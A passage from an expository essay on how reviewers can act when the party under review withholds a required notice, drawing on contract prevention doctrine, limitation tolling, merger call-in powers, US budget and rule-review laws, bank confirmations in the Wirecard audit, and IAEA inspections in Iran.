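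|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Watson's rule | Been at fault, by neglect or refusal | Prevented it | Condition counts as met |
| English law since *King Crude* | Broken the contract | Caused a loss | Damages only, unless the contract provides otherwise |
| German and Swiss codes | Acted in bad faith | Prevented it | Condition counts as met |
| UNIDROIT Principles | Breached a duty of good faith or cooperation | Prevented it | Party cannot rely on the failure |
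| US prevention doctrine | Broken the contract | Contributed materially to it | Court excuses the condition |

Suppose the tanker buyers had meant to send their documents, but a clerk forgot. They would still have broken the contract, which is enough under the US doctrine. Forgetfulness is much harder to describe as bad faith, so the sellers might fail under the German or Swiss code. The same difference would arise if a dam operator's duty engineer forgot to send a notice. A bad-faith test would require the inspectorate to prove why the notice never came, and the operator holds most of the evidence.

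Causation can be hard to prove, because obstruction often destroys the evidence of what would have happened without it. The seller in *Mackay v Dick* could not prove that the machine would have dug 350 cubic yards, since the only agreed test never took place. Under the official comment on section 245, the injured party need not show that the condition would have been met without the breach. The party in breach must prove any claim that the condition would have failed anyway.

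A Delaware case from February 2026 shows how the doctrine applies to a missed deadline. According to Hogan Lovells' *Delaware Court Refuses to Enforce Earn-Out Condition Allegedly Frustrated by Buyer* (2026), Delta Data bought a software company and promised its former owners about $2.3 million more if recurring revenue passed a threshold. A new customer's contract would count toward the threshold only if the customer made its first payment by 31 March 2025. Delta Data sent an invoice due on 29 March. The former owners allege that Delta Data then made no effort to collect and told the customer the invoice could be voided.

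The contract did not say how hard Delta Data had to try. But the court found it reasonable to expect that the company would not deliberately avoid being paid, relying on the duty of good faith that Delaware law implies in every contract. It let the claim go forward, though the former owners still have to prove their allegations. Breach and bad faith are less distinct in practice than in the table, because acting in bad faith can itself be the breach.

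The doctrine does not help a party that simply failed to perform. World Energy had agreed to pay Air Products for work on a California refinery that makes jet fuel. Air Products ended the agreement in February 2025 over missed payments, and World Energy replied that Air Products' wrongdoing had prevented it from paying. Zurn (2026), in *World Energy, LLC v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc*, dismissed the case and called World Energy's breaches "unjustified and unexcused". Delaware Litigation (2026) notes that nothing World Energy put forward excused its failure to perform.

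World Energy's own documents weakened its case. In July 2024 it signed an agreement acknowledging almost $19 million in missed payments and stating that Air Products had fully performed its obligations. It sent its letters blaming Air Products more than a month after the termination.

### When a defendant conceals the claim itself

Most legal claims expire after a fixed number of years, called the limitation period, so a wrongdoer might also avoid court by hiding the facts for long enough. Many legal systems respond by stopping this period from running, which US lawyers call tolling. Under section 32 of England's Limitation Act 1980, if the defendant deliberately conceals a relevant fact, the period begins only when the claimant discovers the concealment or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

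The UK Supreme Court applied this to silence in *Canada Square v Potter* (2023). In 2006 a lender sold Beverley Potter insurance alongside a loan, without telling her that its commission made up more than 95 per cent of what she paid for the policy. She sued in 2018, after the ordinary six-year limit. The Court allowed the claim, holding that deliberately withholding a relevant fact is concealment even if the defendant had no duty to disclose it, though recklessness is not enough. Many US courts are stricter and require either an active step to hide the facts or a duty to reveal them.

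The "required to be submitted" clause in the War Powers Resolution starts a deadline even if the president withholds the report, whereas tolling pauses a deadline so that a defendant can't escape by staying silent until it passes. If an inspectorate had three years to fine a dam operator for failing to report high water, tolling would let it impose the fine in the fifth year, but would not have brought an inspector to the dam while the water was high.

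### Rewriting the dam rule

The Supreme Court stressed in *King Crude* that parties can write their own deeming clause, under which a condition falls away if the debtor's breach causes it to fail. The court objected to judges imposing such a fiction on everyone. Legislatures and licensing bodies can also write these clauses.

The original dam rule has a single trigger: "An inspection begins when the operator notifies the inspectorate that the water has passed 40 metres." A version that is harder to block might read:

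1. The operator must send the inspectorate a gauge reading every day, and must give notice within 24 hours if the water passes 40 metres.
2. An inspection begins when the inspectorate receives that notice or when the notice was due, whichever is earlier.
3. If seven days pass without a valid reading, for any reason, the water counts as having passed 40 metres.
4. If no inspection has begun by 1 October, one begins on that date.
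5. Inspectors may enter the site and take their own readings without the operator's help.

Clause 3 is the deeming clause. The words "for any reason" mean that the inspectorate does not have to prove bad faith or even carelessness. An honest operator with a broken gauge will sometimes get an inspection, but that seems reasonable when nobody knows how high the water is. Requiring fault would be fairer if the consequence were a large fine. Clause 3 also goes further than an adverse inference, in which a court concludes that missing evidence was probably unfavourable, because it applies even if the water was low all week.

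Clause 5 comes from a practical problem in *King Crude*. The sellers asked the Court to imply a term that would make the deposits payable despite the missing documents. The Court found this unworkable because the buyers could not pay into accounts that did not exist. Treating a condition as met achieves little if the next step needs the cooperation of the party that blocked it. A better tanker contract would provide another way to pay the deposit, for example by requiring the buyer to pay the sellers' solicitors if the account is not open by 15 May.

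The fallback date in clause 4 must be chosen carefully, because a party can also gain by letting a date pass. In the Delta Data contract, the company's debt was cancelled if the customer had not paid by 31 March, so the company benefited from collecting slowly. The dam operator, by contrast, gains nothing from letting 1 October pass.

Lord Blackburn's reading of *Mackay v Dick* suggests a more thorough change. The rule could require an inspection every autumn unless the operator proves that the water stayed below 40 metres. An operator who stayed silent would then be inspected, much as the railway builder owed the price even though there had been no trial. The inspectorate would have to visit every dam whose operator could not prove this, and it would need a way to check the proof it received.

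Every rule that depends on obstruction works only if somebody discovers the obstruction and proves it. The parties in the contract cases were well placed to do so. The seller of the digging machine knew that there had been no trial, and the tanker sellers knew that no account had opened. One of the former owners suing Delta Data had stayed on at the company and negotiated the customer's contract himself. An inspectorate that receives no notice does not know whether there was anything to report, so the words "when the notice was due" in clause 2 help it only after it learns the water level some other way. Clauses 3 and 4 avoid this difficulty, because the inspectorate can notice a missing reading or check the date from its own office. But an operator who sends a false reading of 39 metres every day defeats clause 3 as well, and the inspectors will not arrive until October.

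## Reviews that start without a report

An inspectorate can stop relying on the dam operator's notice in three ways. It can forbid the operator to raise the water without permission, inspect on fixed dates, or keep the right to inspect whenever it chooses, which lawyers call own-motion review. Fixed dates and own-motion review make premise 1 of the argument for circumvention false, because a review can begin without the operator's input. Requiring permission leaves premise 1 true, since the inspectorate still waits for an application, but it usually makes premise 4 false. An operator who sends nothing must keep the water low and lose electricity sales, which will normally cost it more than an inspection.

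### Permission in merger control

Competition authorities require permission for large mergers because it is hard to separate two companies once they have combined their staff and factories. Most large economies require companies to notify an authority before any merger above a certain size, and then to wait. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the companies notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more documents, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply them. In the European Union, companies cannot complete a notifiable merger until the European Commission clears it. The Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and, if it has serious doubts, at least 90 more for an in-depth investigation.

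Companies therefore can't merge without filing, but once they have filed, they can merge if the authority doesn't respond in time. When the US waiting period runs out, the companies may merge, although the agencies can still sue them later. If the Commission misses its deadline, EU law treats the merger as approved. These deadlines protect companies from an authority that never answers, but they also let mergers through when the authority is too busy to review them. A dam inspectorate might reasonably reject that risk and require a written decision every time.

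Companies that merge without the required notification break the law even if the merger is harmless. In the United States they owe a penalty for each day of the violation, and the agencies can still ask a court to break up the merged company. The Commission can fine the companies up to 10 per cent of turnover and order them to separate. Somebody still has to discover the merger, but rivals, customers and shareholders generally notice when one large company buys another. A permission requirement is harder to enforce against an operator who can raise the water at night and lower it by morning, because people are less likely to notice.

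A party that must ask for permission can still withhold information from its application, because it decides, at least at first, what the reviewer reads. An operator asking to raise the water level could attach the survey that found the wall sound and leave out the one that found a crack. A company that sells most of a country's oat milk could describe its market as "soft drinks", where its share is tiny.

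Authorities limit this by specifying what the file must contain. The US form has long required studies that a company's directors and officers used to judge how a deal would affect competition. In the EU, the Commission's deadline does not start until the notification is complete, so an obvious gap delays the applicant's merger. Authorities can also question rivals and customers, and fine companies that mislead them. The applicant must still file something, but it can leave out a document, and these measures don't help much if nobody outside the company suspects that the document exists.

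The main drawback is delay, mostly for harmless cases. The Commission clears the great majority of mergers without an in-depth investigation, but all of them have to wait. Size thresholds keep the number of filings manageable, but they also mean that small deals go through without review, including some that matter.

### Inspections on fixed dates

Scheduled reviews need neither a notice nor an application. FERC, for example, requires an independent engineer to inspect larger or more hazardous dams every five years.

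Inspections on fixed dates are much better at catching slow damage, such as a wall that cracks over a decade, than problems that develop quickly, such as a faulty sensor. At Taum Sauk, 80 days passed between the September spill and the breach. If inspection dates are unrelated to when a problem starts, an inspection every five years has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within a given 80-day period, and a yearly inspection has a 22 per cent chance. Inspections are certain to catch a problem of that length only if they happen at least every 80 days.

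An operator who knows the inspection date can also lower the water the week before. The inspector's measurements will then be accurate but won't reflect the dam's usual conditions. Unannounced visits between the scheduled ones make this riskier for the operator, but the inspectorate needs the power to make them.

### Calling in small mergers

Merger authorities wanted a similar power because their thresholds are usually based on revenue, and a young company can be an important competitor before it sells much. Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer, had very little revenue when the DNA-sequencing company Illumina bought it in 2021. *Top Court's Illumina Grail Ruling Deals Major Blow to EU Merger Policy* gives the price as $7.1 billion. Neither company had hidden the deal, but it did not meet the thresholds.

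The European Commission tried to fill this gap with Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer mergers to it. A&O Shearman's *Illumina/GRAIL* explains that in March 2021 the Commission began encouraging referrals even of deals below both EU and national thresholds. France referred Illumina's purchase of Grail, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). Illumina completed the purchase before the Commission decided. The Commission then fined Illumina €432 million, prohibited the merger and ordered it to sell Grail.

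In September 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the decisions that had accepted the referrals. It held that the Commission may not encourage or accept a referral from a national authority that has no power to examine the deal under its own law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024). The Court emphasized legal certainty, because companies need to know in advance whether they must seek approval. Because the Commission lacked jurisdiction, its fine no longer stood, as Illumina (2024) announced. By then Illumina had already spun Grail off as a separate company.

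The Court's concern was reasonable, because a company that checks every published threshold and falls below them all has followed the law. If the Commission can still take up the case, the company learns little from the thresholds, and the legal scholar Tzanaki points out that the exception could override the rule. But a country can get around the judgment by giving its own authority the power to examine small mergers.

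Weil's *Catch Me If You Can* counts eight national authorities that already had "call-in" powers, which let them demand a notification for a deal below the thresholds: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Italy's law limits the authority's discretion. It can use the power only if it sees concrete risks to competition, the companies exceed a minimum size, and no more than six months have passed since the deal closed. The European Commission's power to designate AI models for stricter duties on its own initiative serves a similar purpose.

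In 2024, Italy used its power on the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI start-up. Crowell & Moring's *How Illumina/Grail Is Affecting EU Merger Control 1 Year On* explains that Run:ai's turnover was too low to meet Italy's ordinary thresholds. Italy referred the deal to the Commission, which cleared it without conditions. Nvidia challenged the referral in court anyway, which suggests companies care about the precedent as well as the outcome of their own case.

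That lawsuit has made the Commission cautious. Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II*, from mid-2026, reports that the Commission had accepted no further call-in referrals in the 18 months since Run:ai, and that the EU's General Court was expected to rule within months. Geoffrey Gray, an Irish official, said that if Nvidia won, several national authorities might review the same deal at different times (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). On 23 June 2026 the Commission's competition department and all 27 national authorities nevertheless issued a joint statement supporting call-in powers, according to CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*.

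Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* notes that some authorities also investigate small mergers as possible abuses of a dominant position, which the Court of Justice allowed in its 2023 *Towercast* judgment. Luxembourg, which has no merger control, can still use Article 22 in its original form. The General Court confirmed this in July 2025 in a case about a brewery's purchase of a drinks distributor. The Commission cleared that purchase only after the companies agreed to sell part of the business, so at least one small deal that was referred had a problem.

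An authority with call-in powers still has to find out which deals to call in. Authorities learn of many deals from the press and from complaints, so they could miss a quiet purchase of a small company. A dam inspectorate that may enter any site has the same difficulty if it oversees 500 dams and does not know which one to visit.

### Spending that the President withholds

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 goes further than the War Powers Resolution because it has someone other than the President send a missing notice. Congress passed it after Richard Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had approved. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a president who wants to cancel such spending must send Congress a "special message", and may then withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. Unless Congress passes a law cancelling the money in that time, agencies must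 be allowed to spend it. A president may also postpone spending for a few permitted reasons, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year on 30 September.

If a president withholds money and sends no message, the Comptroller General must report this to Congress. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Under the U.S. Code (2001), the report has "the same effect" as a message from the President, so the 45 days can begin without one. Read literally, the provision lets the President withhold the money for 45 days without requesting it, but it also sets an end date for a withholding that was otherwise indefinite.

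The Comptroller General can also report an error if a president describes a cancellation as a postponement. According to an older GAO statement, that report nullifies the process the president's message started and begins the right one. If the money stays frozen, the Comptroller General may sue to release it after giving Congress 25 days' notice while it is in session. The War Powers Resolution gives no official the power to correct a president's report, which is why presidents can leave out the relevant section.

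The Act also sets a fixed date. Under the U.S. Code, the President must send Congress a list of the withheld money that earlier messages covered by the 10th of each month. Congress can easily tell when a list is missing, but not when it omits an item.

GAO used its reporting power repeatedly in 2025, often without help from the agencies. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) examined grants from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The President had sent no message about them, and FEMA's parent department did not answer GAO's repeated requests for information. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had also taken down a website with its instructions on when agencies could spend their money, though a court later ordered it to restore the site. GAO relied instead on public spending data, agency statements and sworn evidence from lawsuits.

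One part of the decision concerned a grant for public broadcasters' emergency-warning equipment. On 1 May 2025 the President ordered agencies to stop funding the broadcasters NPR and PBS. GAO found from FEMA's own entries in a public database that FEMA withdrew almost all the unspent grant money a week later and restored it on 5 June. GAO concluded that the withdrawal broke the law even though the money had been restored. Because GAO could use these public records, the executive branch's silence towards it did little to hinder the review in this case.

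Of ten decisions from 2025 on GAO's website, four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed. In one case, the Interior Department paused a water-recycling programme for about a month, which GAO considered an ordinary delay. The 2025 results don't fit well with the claim by OMB's director, Russell Vought, that GAO's legal findings depend on whether a Democrat is in the White House. GAO's 2021 decision that President Biden's pause in border-wall spending was lawful gives his claim some support.

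GAO's work was slow. *Government Watchdog Finds Trump Has Illegally Impounded Funding for 4th Time*, from Senator Patty Murray's office, reports that GAO had opened 46 investigations by the time it found a fourth violation that summer. Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* reports an autumn 2026 finding that the government had failed to spend $78 million for health research the year before. The Act was meant to give Congress a choice while the money is still available, which a report cannot do after the money has expired.

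Most of these findings had little effect. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026) cites a count of 12 violations by December 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits* reported that GAO had called a lawsuit a "last resort", and GAO had not filed one by mid-November 2026. Recipients of the money sometimes had more success by suing. In March 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ordered FEMA to stop blocking certain grants, and FEMA says it then let the recipients draw on them. In GAO's cases the missing notice did arrive, so the failure lay with those who could have acted on it.

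The Supreme Court may have narrowed the alternatives. In September 2025 it let the administration withhold foreign aid while a lawsuit continued, writing that the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the Act did not allow the suit. Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*, citing Politico, interprets this to mean that only GAO can sue over violations of the Act. The order was more tentative, and the Court added that it was not a final ruling on the merits. If the article's interpretation is right, enforcing the Act in court depends on whether one official, the comptroller general, is willing to sue.

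### A notice sent five days before the money expires

The foreign aid case involved a different tactic, the "pocket rescission", in which the President sends the required message so late that the money expires before the 45 days are over. President Trump used it on $4.9 billion in 2025 and on $810 million, mostly for domestic programmes, on 25 September 2026. The $810 million was due to expire on 30 September, but the 45 days could not end before 9 November. The House was in recess until after the November elections.

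The White House argues that the Act allows a president to withhold money until it expires because it does not expressly forbid this. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) replies that the Act requires the government to make money available unless Congress cancels it. GAO has the better argument, though the Act permits 45 days of withholding and does not address what happens if the money expires first. On the White House's reading, a president could cancel any unspent money in the last weeks of the year without Congress's consent, and it is hard to see why Congress would have passed a law against impoundment that allowed this. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) predicted that GAO's opinion would have little practical effect unless it went to court.

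Budget experts who spoke to Talking Points Memo for *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* argued that the administration had been withholding the money without telling Congress before it sent the late message, although the Act required a message as soon as it decided not to spend the money. A bill from Representative Brendan Boyle would make OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. The administration would then gain nothing from a late notice, and no one would have to prove when the President made his decision.

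A president can also weaken the Act by choosing who sends the missing notice. Late in 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, as Comptroller General for a 15-year term. By law, a commission of congressional leaders and committee members recommends candidates, but this time it never met. Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" and that he had deliberately not read GAO's findings on withheld money, so as not to prejudge them. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reported that a Senate committee advanced his nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December. He still needed the full Senate's approval. If confirmed, he would decide whether to report on OMB, the office he came from, which GAO had investigated.

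### Rules that agencies never submitted

GAO's opinions had much larger consequences under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act requires agencies to submit each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to the Comptroller General before it takes effect. Congress then has a limited period to cancel the rule by a simple majority in each chamber, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The cancellation takes effect only if the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. After that, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it.

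An agency that thinks its document is not a rule will not submit it to Congress, so the review period never begins. Congress has worked around this by asking GAO whether the document is a rule. If GAO concludes that it is, GAO's opinion counts as the submission and starts a review period of 60 legislative days, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Act does not mention this procedure, which rests on Congress's own practice.

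In November 2024 the Interior Department issued a plan for managing federal land in central Yukon, a region of Alaska, but did not submit it to Congress. GAO concluded on 25 June 2025 that the plan was a rule. The next day Senator Dan Sullivan had GAO's opinion printed in the *Congressional Record*, Congress's official journal. On 3 September the House took up a resolution against the plan (Congressional Record, 2025). The resolution cites the opinion and the pages where it was printed, instead of a submission from Interior.

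Congress had never used the Act against such land plans before 2025, when it voted against five. By 10 December, Trump had signed 17 resolutions against rules of all kinds, more than were signed in any earlier year (Ballotpedia, 2025). As with the FEMA grants, silence did not prevent review. Interior declined to give GAO its legal view of at least one plan, and GAO answered the question without it (American College of Environmental Lawyers, 2026).

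GAO supplied missing notices under both the Congressional Review Act and the Impoundment Control Act in the same year. In the Congressional Review Act cases, the President and majorities in both chambers wanted to cancel plans left by the previous administration, and the officials who had written them were gone. In the Impoundment Control Act cases, GAO found against the sitting President, whose party controlled Congress.

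Congress also cancelled three waivers that GAO found were not rules under the Act. The waivers let California set its own vehicle-emission standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency, under its new leadership, had sent them to Congress anyway. After an election, an agency that once had a reason to withhold a document may want Congress to strike it down.

Critics object that this procedure lets politicians pick their targets. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that Republican lawmakers used it to seek out older documents that agencies had never submitted. It describes the procedure as new in 2025, although Congress had already used a GAO opinion in 2018 to cancel a five-year-old bulletin on car loans. A stronger objection is that a majority can wait until it has a friendly president, because the review period starts only after a member of Congress asks GAO for an opinion. Representative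 Celeste Maloy asked about the plan for Utah's Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument, and GAO declared it a rule in January 2026, a year after the plan came out. Many older land plans could be challenged in the same way, and people who hold grazing or drilling permits under them cannot know which ones Congress will choose.

GAO has consistently treated land plans as rules, as NACo's *Congress advances resolutions to overturn three Bureau of Land Management resource management* points out, so Interior had warning that it should submit them. An agency should not gain permanent protection by ignoring a duty to report. But Congress could prevent that without leaving plans open to review forever, for instance by requiring members to request an opinion within two years of a plan's publication. Italy's competition authority has six months from closing to call in a merger, but the Congressional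 Review Act sets no such limit for a rule that an agency never submitted.

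## Second sources for the same information

A reviewer that can open a case on its own still needs a source of information, such as the public spending data GAO used. Such data are a *second source*, a channel that gives the reviewer the same information without going through the gatekeeper. A second source makes premise 2 of the argument for circumvention false, because the gatekeeper is no longer the only party who can supply the input. How much it helps depends mostly on whether the gatekeeper can influence it too.

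### Independence and its price

Suppose a dam inspectorate hears from a farmer, a satellite company and a visiting engineer, and each notices half of the times the water passes 40 metres. Two sources are independent if learning that one missed a crossing does not change the chance that the other missed it. If all three are independent, they all miss the same crossing with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the inspectorate hears about 87.5 per cent of crossings.

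Now suppose that none of the three takes its own measurements, and all rely on readings that the operator publishes. If the operator publishes false readings for half of the crossings, all three miss the same half, so together they miss 50 per cent, as each would alone.

Most real sources are only partly independent. The operator might be able to deceive all three in a fifth of crossings, perhaps by raising the water only on foggy nights. If the sources are independent the rest of the time, and each still catches half of all crossings, together they miss about 24 per cent. Adding more sources of the same kind cannot bring the share missed below 20 per cent, so the inspectorate would do better to buy one instrument that works in fog.

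Extra sources also produce more false alarms. If each source wrongly reports high water in 5 per cent of harmless years, three independent sources will produce at least one false alarm in about 14 per cent of those years (1 − 0.95³). With ten crossings in a hundred years, as in the earlier example, a single source would give the inspectorate five true alarms and four or five false ones. Three sources would give it about nine true alarms and thirteen false ones, so inspectors would find low water on most of their visits.

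The inspectorate could wait until two of the three sources raise an alarm. False alarms would then fall to about 0.7 per cent of harmless years, but it would catch only half of the crossings, no more than with one source. If an inspection takes a day's work and a missed crossing can flood a valley, it makes more sense to act on any single alarm.

### Asking the bank directly

Auditors have detailed rules for keeping a second source of information out of the audited company's control. A dishonest company can forge a bank statement to support a false cash balance in its accounts. Auditors therefore ask the bank for the balance and receive the answer directly from the bank, a procedure called *external confirmation*.

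In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, adopted a new standard on confirmation in 2023. It explained in the Federal Register (2023) that its inspectors kept finding problems with how auditors used confirmations. It had also brought enforcement cases, including some against auditors who failed to keep control of the confirmation process.

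The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to accounts for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires the auditor to choose which balances to check, send the requests and receive the replies. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again directly. If no direct reply comes, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered and look for other evidence. The auditor must also watch for signs of tampering, such as a reply from an unexpected email address. The auditor may use an online service to carry the messages, but not if the company could override the service's controls, for instance because it owns the service.

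The wording of the request also affects the evidence it produces. An auditor can state the balance and ask the bank whether it agrees, or leave the figure blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that a blank form may produce more reliable evidence, though fewer recipients may reply because it takes more work. Some requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Auditors cannot rely on those alone, because a missing reply might mean that the recipient agrees or that nobody opened the letter.

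The German payments company Wirecard shows the risk of an auditor getting bank information through the client's associates instead of directly from the bank. Wirecard said that partner companies processed payments for it in Asian countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held large sums from this business at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for about a decade. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, people with first-hand knowledge said EY did not check with OCBC between 2016 and 2018. It relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

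The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that in March 2016 a director of the trustee company almost revealed the truth because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard's managers rushed to explain his statement, and he then confirmed to EY that he held the cash. EY now had the same answer from Wirecard and the trustee, but not from the bank. EY has pointed to Singapore's bank secrecy laws, but such laws usually let an account holder consent to disclosure, so EY could have asked the trustee for that consent.

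In 2019 Wirecard said that the money had moved to the Philippines. In June 2020 EY asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands to investigate documents that placed more than €800 million there (Inquirer Business, *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*, 2020). The bank denied that Wirecard was a client, as did BDO Unibank, the other bank named in the documents (Fortune, 2020). Wirecard filed for insolvency the same month, after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever held an escrow account with it (Fortune, 2020).

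A direct question to OCBC in 2016 would probably have exposed the fraud four years earlier. But even a reply from the right bank can be false. BDO blamed a rogue employee for forging its officers' signatures, and an auditor who had written to that employee might have received a false answer directly from the bank. To address this risk, auditors following AS 2310 should choose recipients who know the facts and consider whether those recipients have any reason to mislead.

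### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared sites

Confirmation works well for checking what a party has declared, but finding things it didn't declare is much harder. Nuclear inspectors had to change their methods in the 1990s to attempt this.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. According to a 2002 IAEA booklet, inspectors used to focus on declared material, and their routine access was generally limited to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. Iraq accepted these inspections but ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they did not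 normally enter.

Inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but also needed to know whether they were complete. In February 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to make "special inspections" beyond the routine ones, though it expected them to be rare, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). Over the following years the IAEA also came to rely on three other ways of finding undeclared activity.

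The first was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with cloths, and laboratories measure the uranium in the dust. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that are hard to clean up completely, so the dust can show how far a plant has enriched its uranium. For example, Iran declared that its plants at Natanz enriched uranium to less than 5 per cent. Samples taken there up to August 2009 contained particles enriched to at most 4.4 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

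Commercial satellite images show excavation, new buildings and traffic, and the IAEA can buy them without asking the country being inspected. They cannot show what is happening inside a building. Dust samples can, but only if inspectors know which building to visit and can get inside. The two methods tend to fail in different situations, so they are more useful together than two satellites would be.

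The Additional Protocol is a model agreement from 1997 that countries can add to their basic agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to give inspectors more access. It requires a country to declare far more about its nuclear industry and to let inspectors into any place on a nuclear site, as well as various other locations. The IAEA aims to rule out undeclared nuclear activity only in countries that have accepted the Protocol. For 2001, it could do so for nine of them.

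### When a country must report a new plant

The IAEA also changed Code 3.1, the rule that sets when countries must report new facilities. Under the original version, countries had to submit design information "normally not later than 180 days" before a facility first received nuclear material, so a country could build an entire enrichment plant before it had to tell the IAEA. After the board's decisions in 1992, the IAEA asked countries to accept a version that requires preliminary information as soon as they decide to build. Iran agreed to this version in February 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one.

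The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Iran said that construction had begun in the second half of 2007 and that the plant would start operating in 2011. The old rule would not have required Iran to report the plant until mid-2010 at the soonest, but under the new rule Iran was about two years late, even by its own account.

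The IAEA also had evidence against that account. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments alleged that the design work had started in 2006, and the design details they gave the IAEA matched what inspectors found at the site. Iran said that Fordow was one of several emergency sites it had prepared in case of military attack, and that its nuclear organisation had taken it over only in 2007. Satellite images could not settle this, because tunnels built for different purposes look much alike. The IAEA asked for the original engineering drawings and for access to the people who had designed the plant.

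The governments that supplied the information were independent of Iran, but some were its adversaries. In a separate dispute over alleged weapons studies, Iran called the documents forgeries, and the IAEA suggested that the governments that provided them share more of them with Iran. A reviewer can reasonably use a hostile source to decide where to look if it then checks the claim by other means, as the inspectors did at Fordow.

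The legal position was less clear than the facts. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), from six months before the Fordow announcement, said that Iran could not abandon the new Code 3.1 on its own. But the adviser found it difficult to conclude that following the old version in itself breached Iran's main safeguards agreement. That agreement requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the IAEA had accepted the old version's 180-day rule as meeting this requirement for about 22 years. The reporting trigger in the old Code 3.1 was too narrow, and satellites alone could not have fixed that. They might have revealed the construction, but Iran would not yet have had to report it.

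Some second sources also need the gatekeeper's consent. Iran stopped applying both the new Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent just before those attacks, but it cannot give the stockpile's current size or location. In early 2026 the IAEA used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels.

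Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran says that American threats of further attacks make it impossible to discuss inspections. The attacks drove the inspectors out, so Iran did not cause all the gaps in the IAEA's information, but the inspectors' absence doesn't explain why Iran has not told the IAEA where the plant is.

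In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the underlying finding predates the bombing and concerns Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Inspectors had collected those traces before Iran cut back their access in 2021, and Iran could not take the samples back.

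### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many industries, the party under review chooses and pays its outside auditor, and AI developers often have the same arrangement with the evaluators who test their models. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to find nothing wrong.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a certified outside auditor and submit a yearly audit. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around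 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
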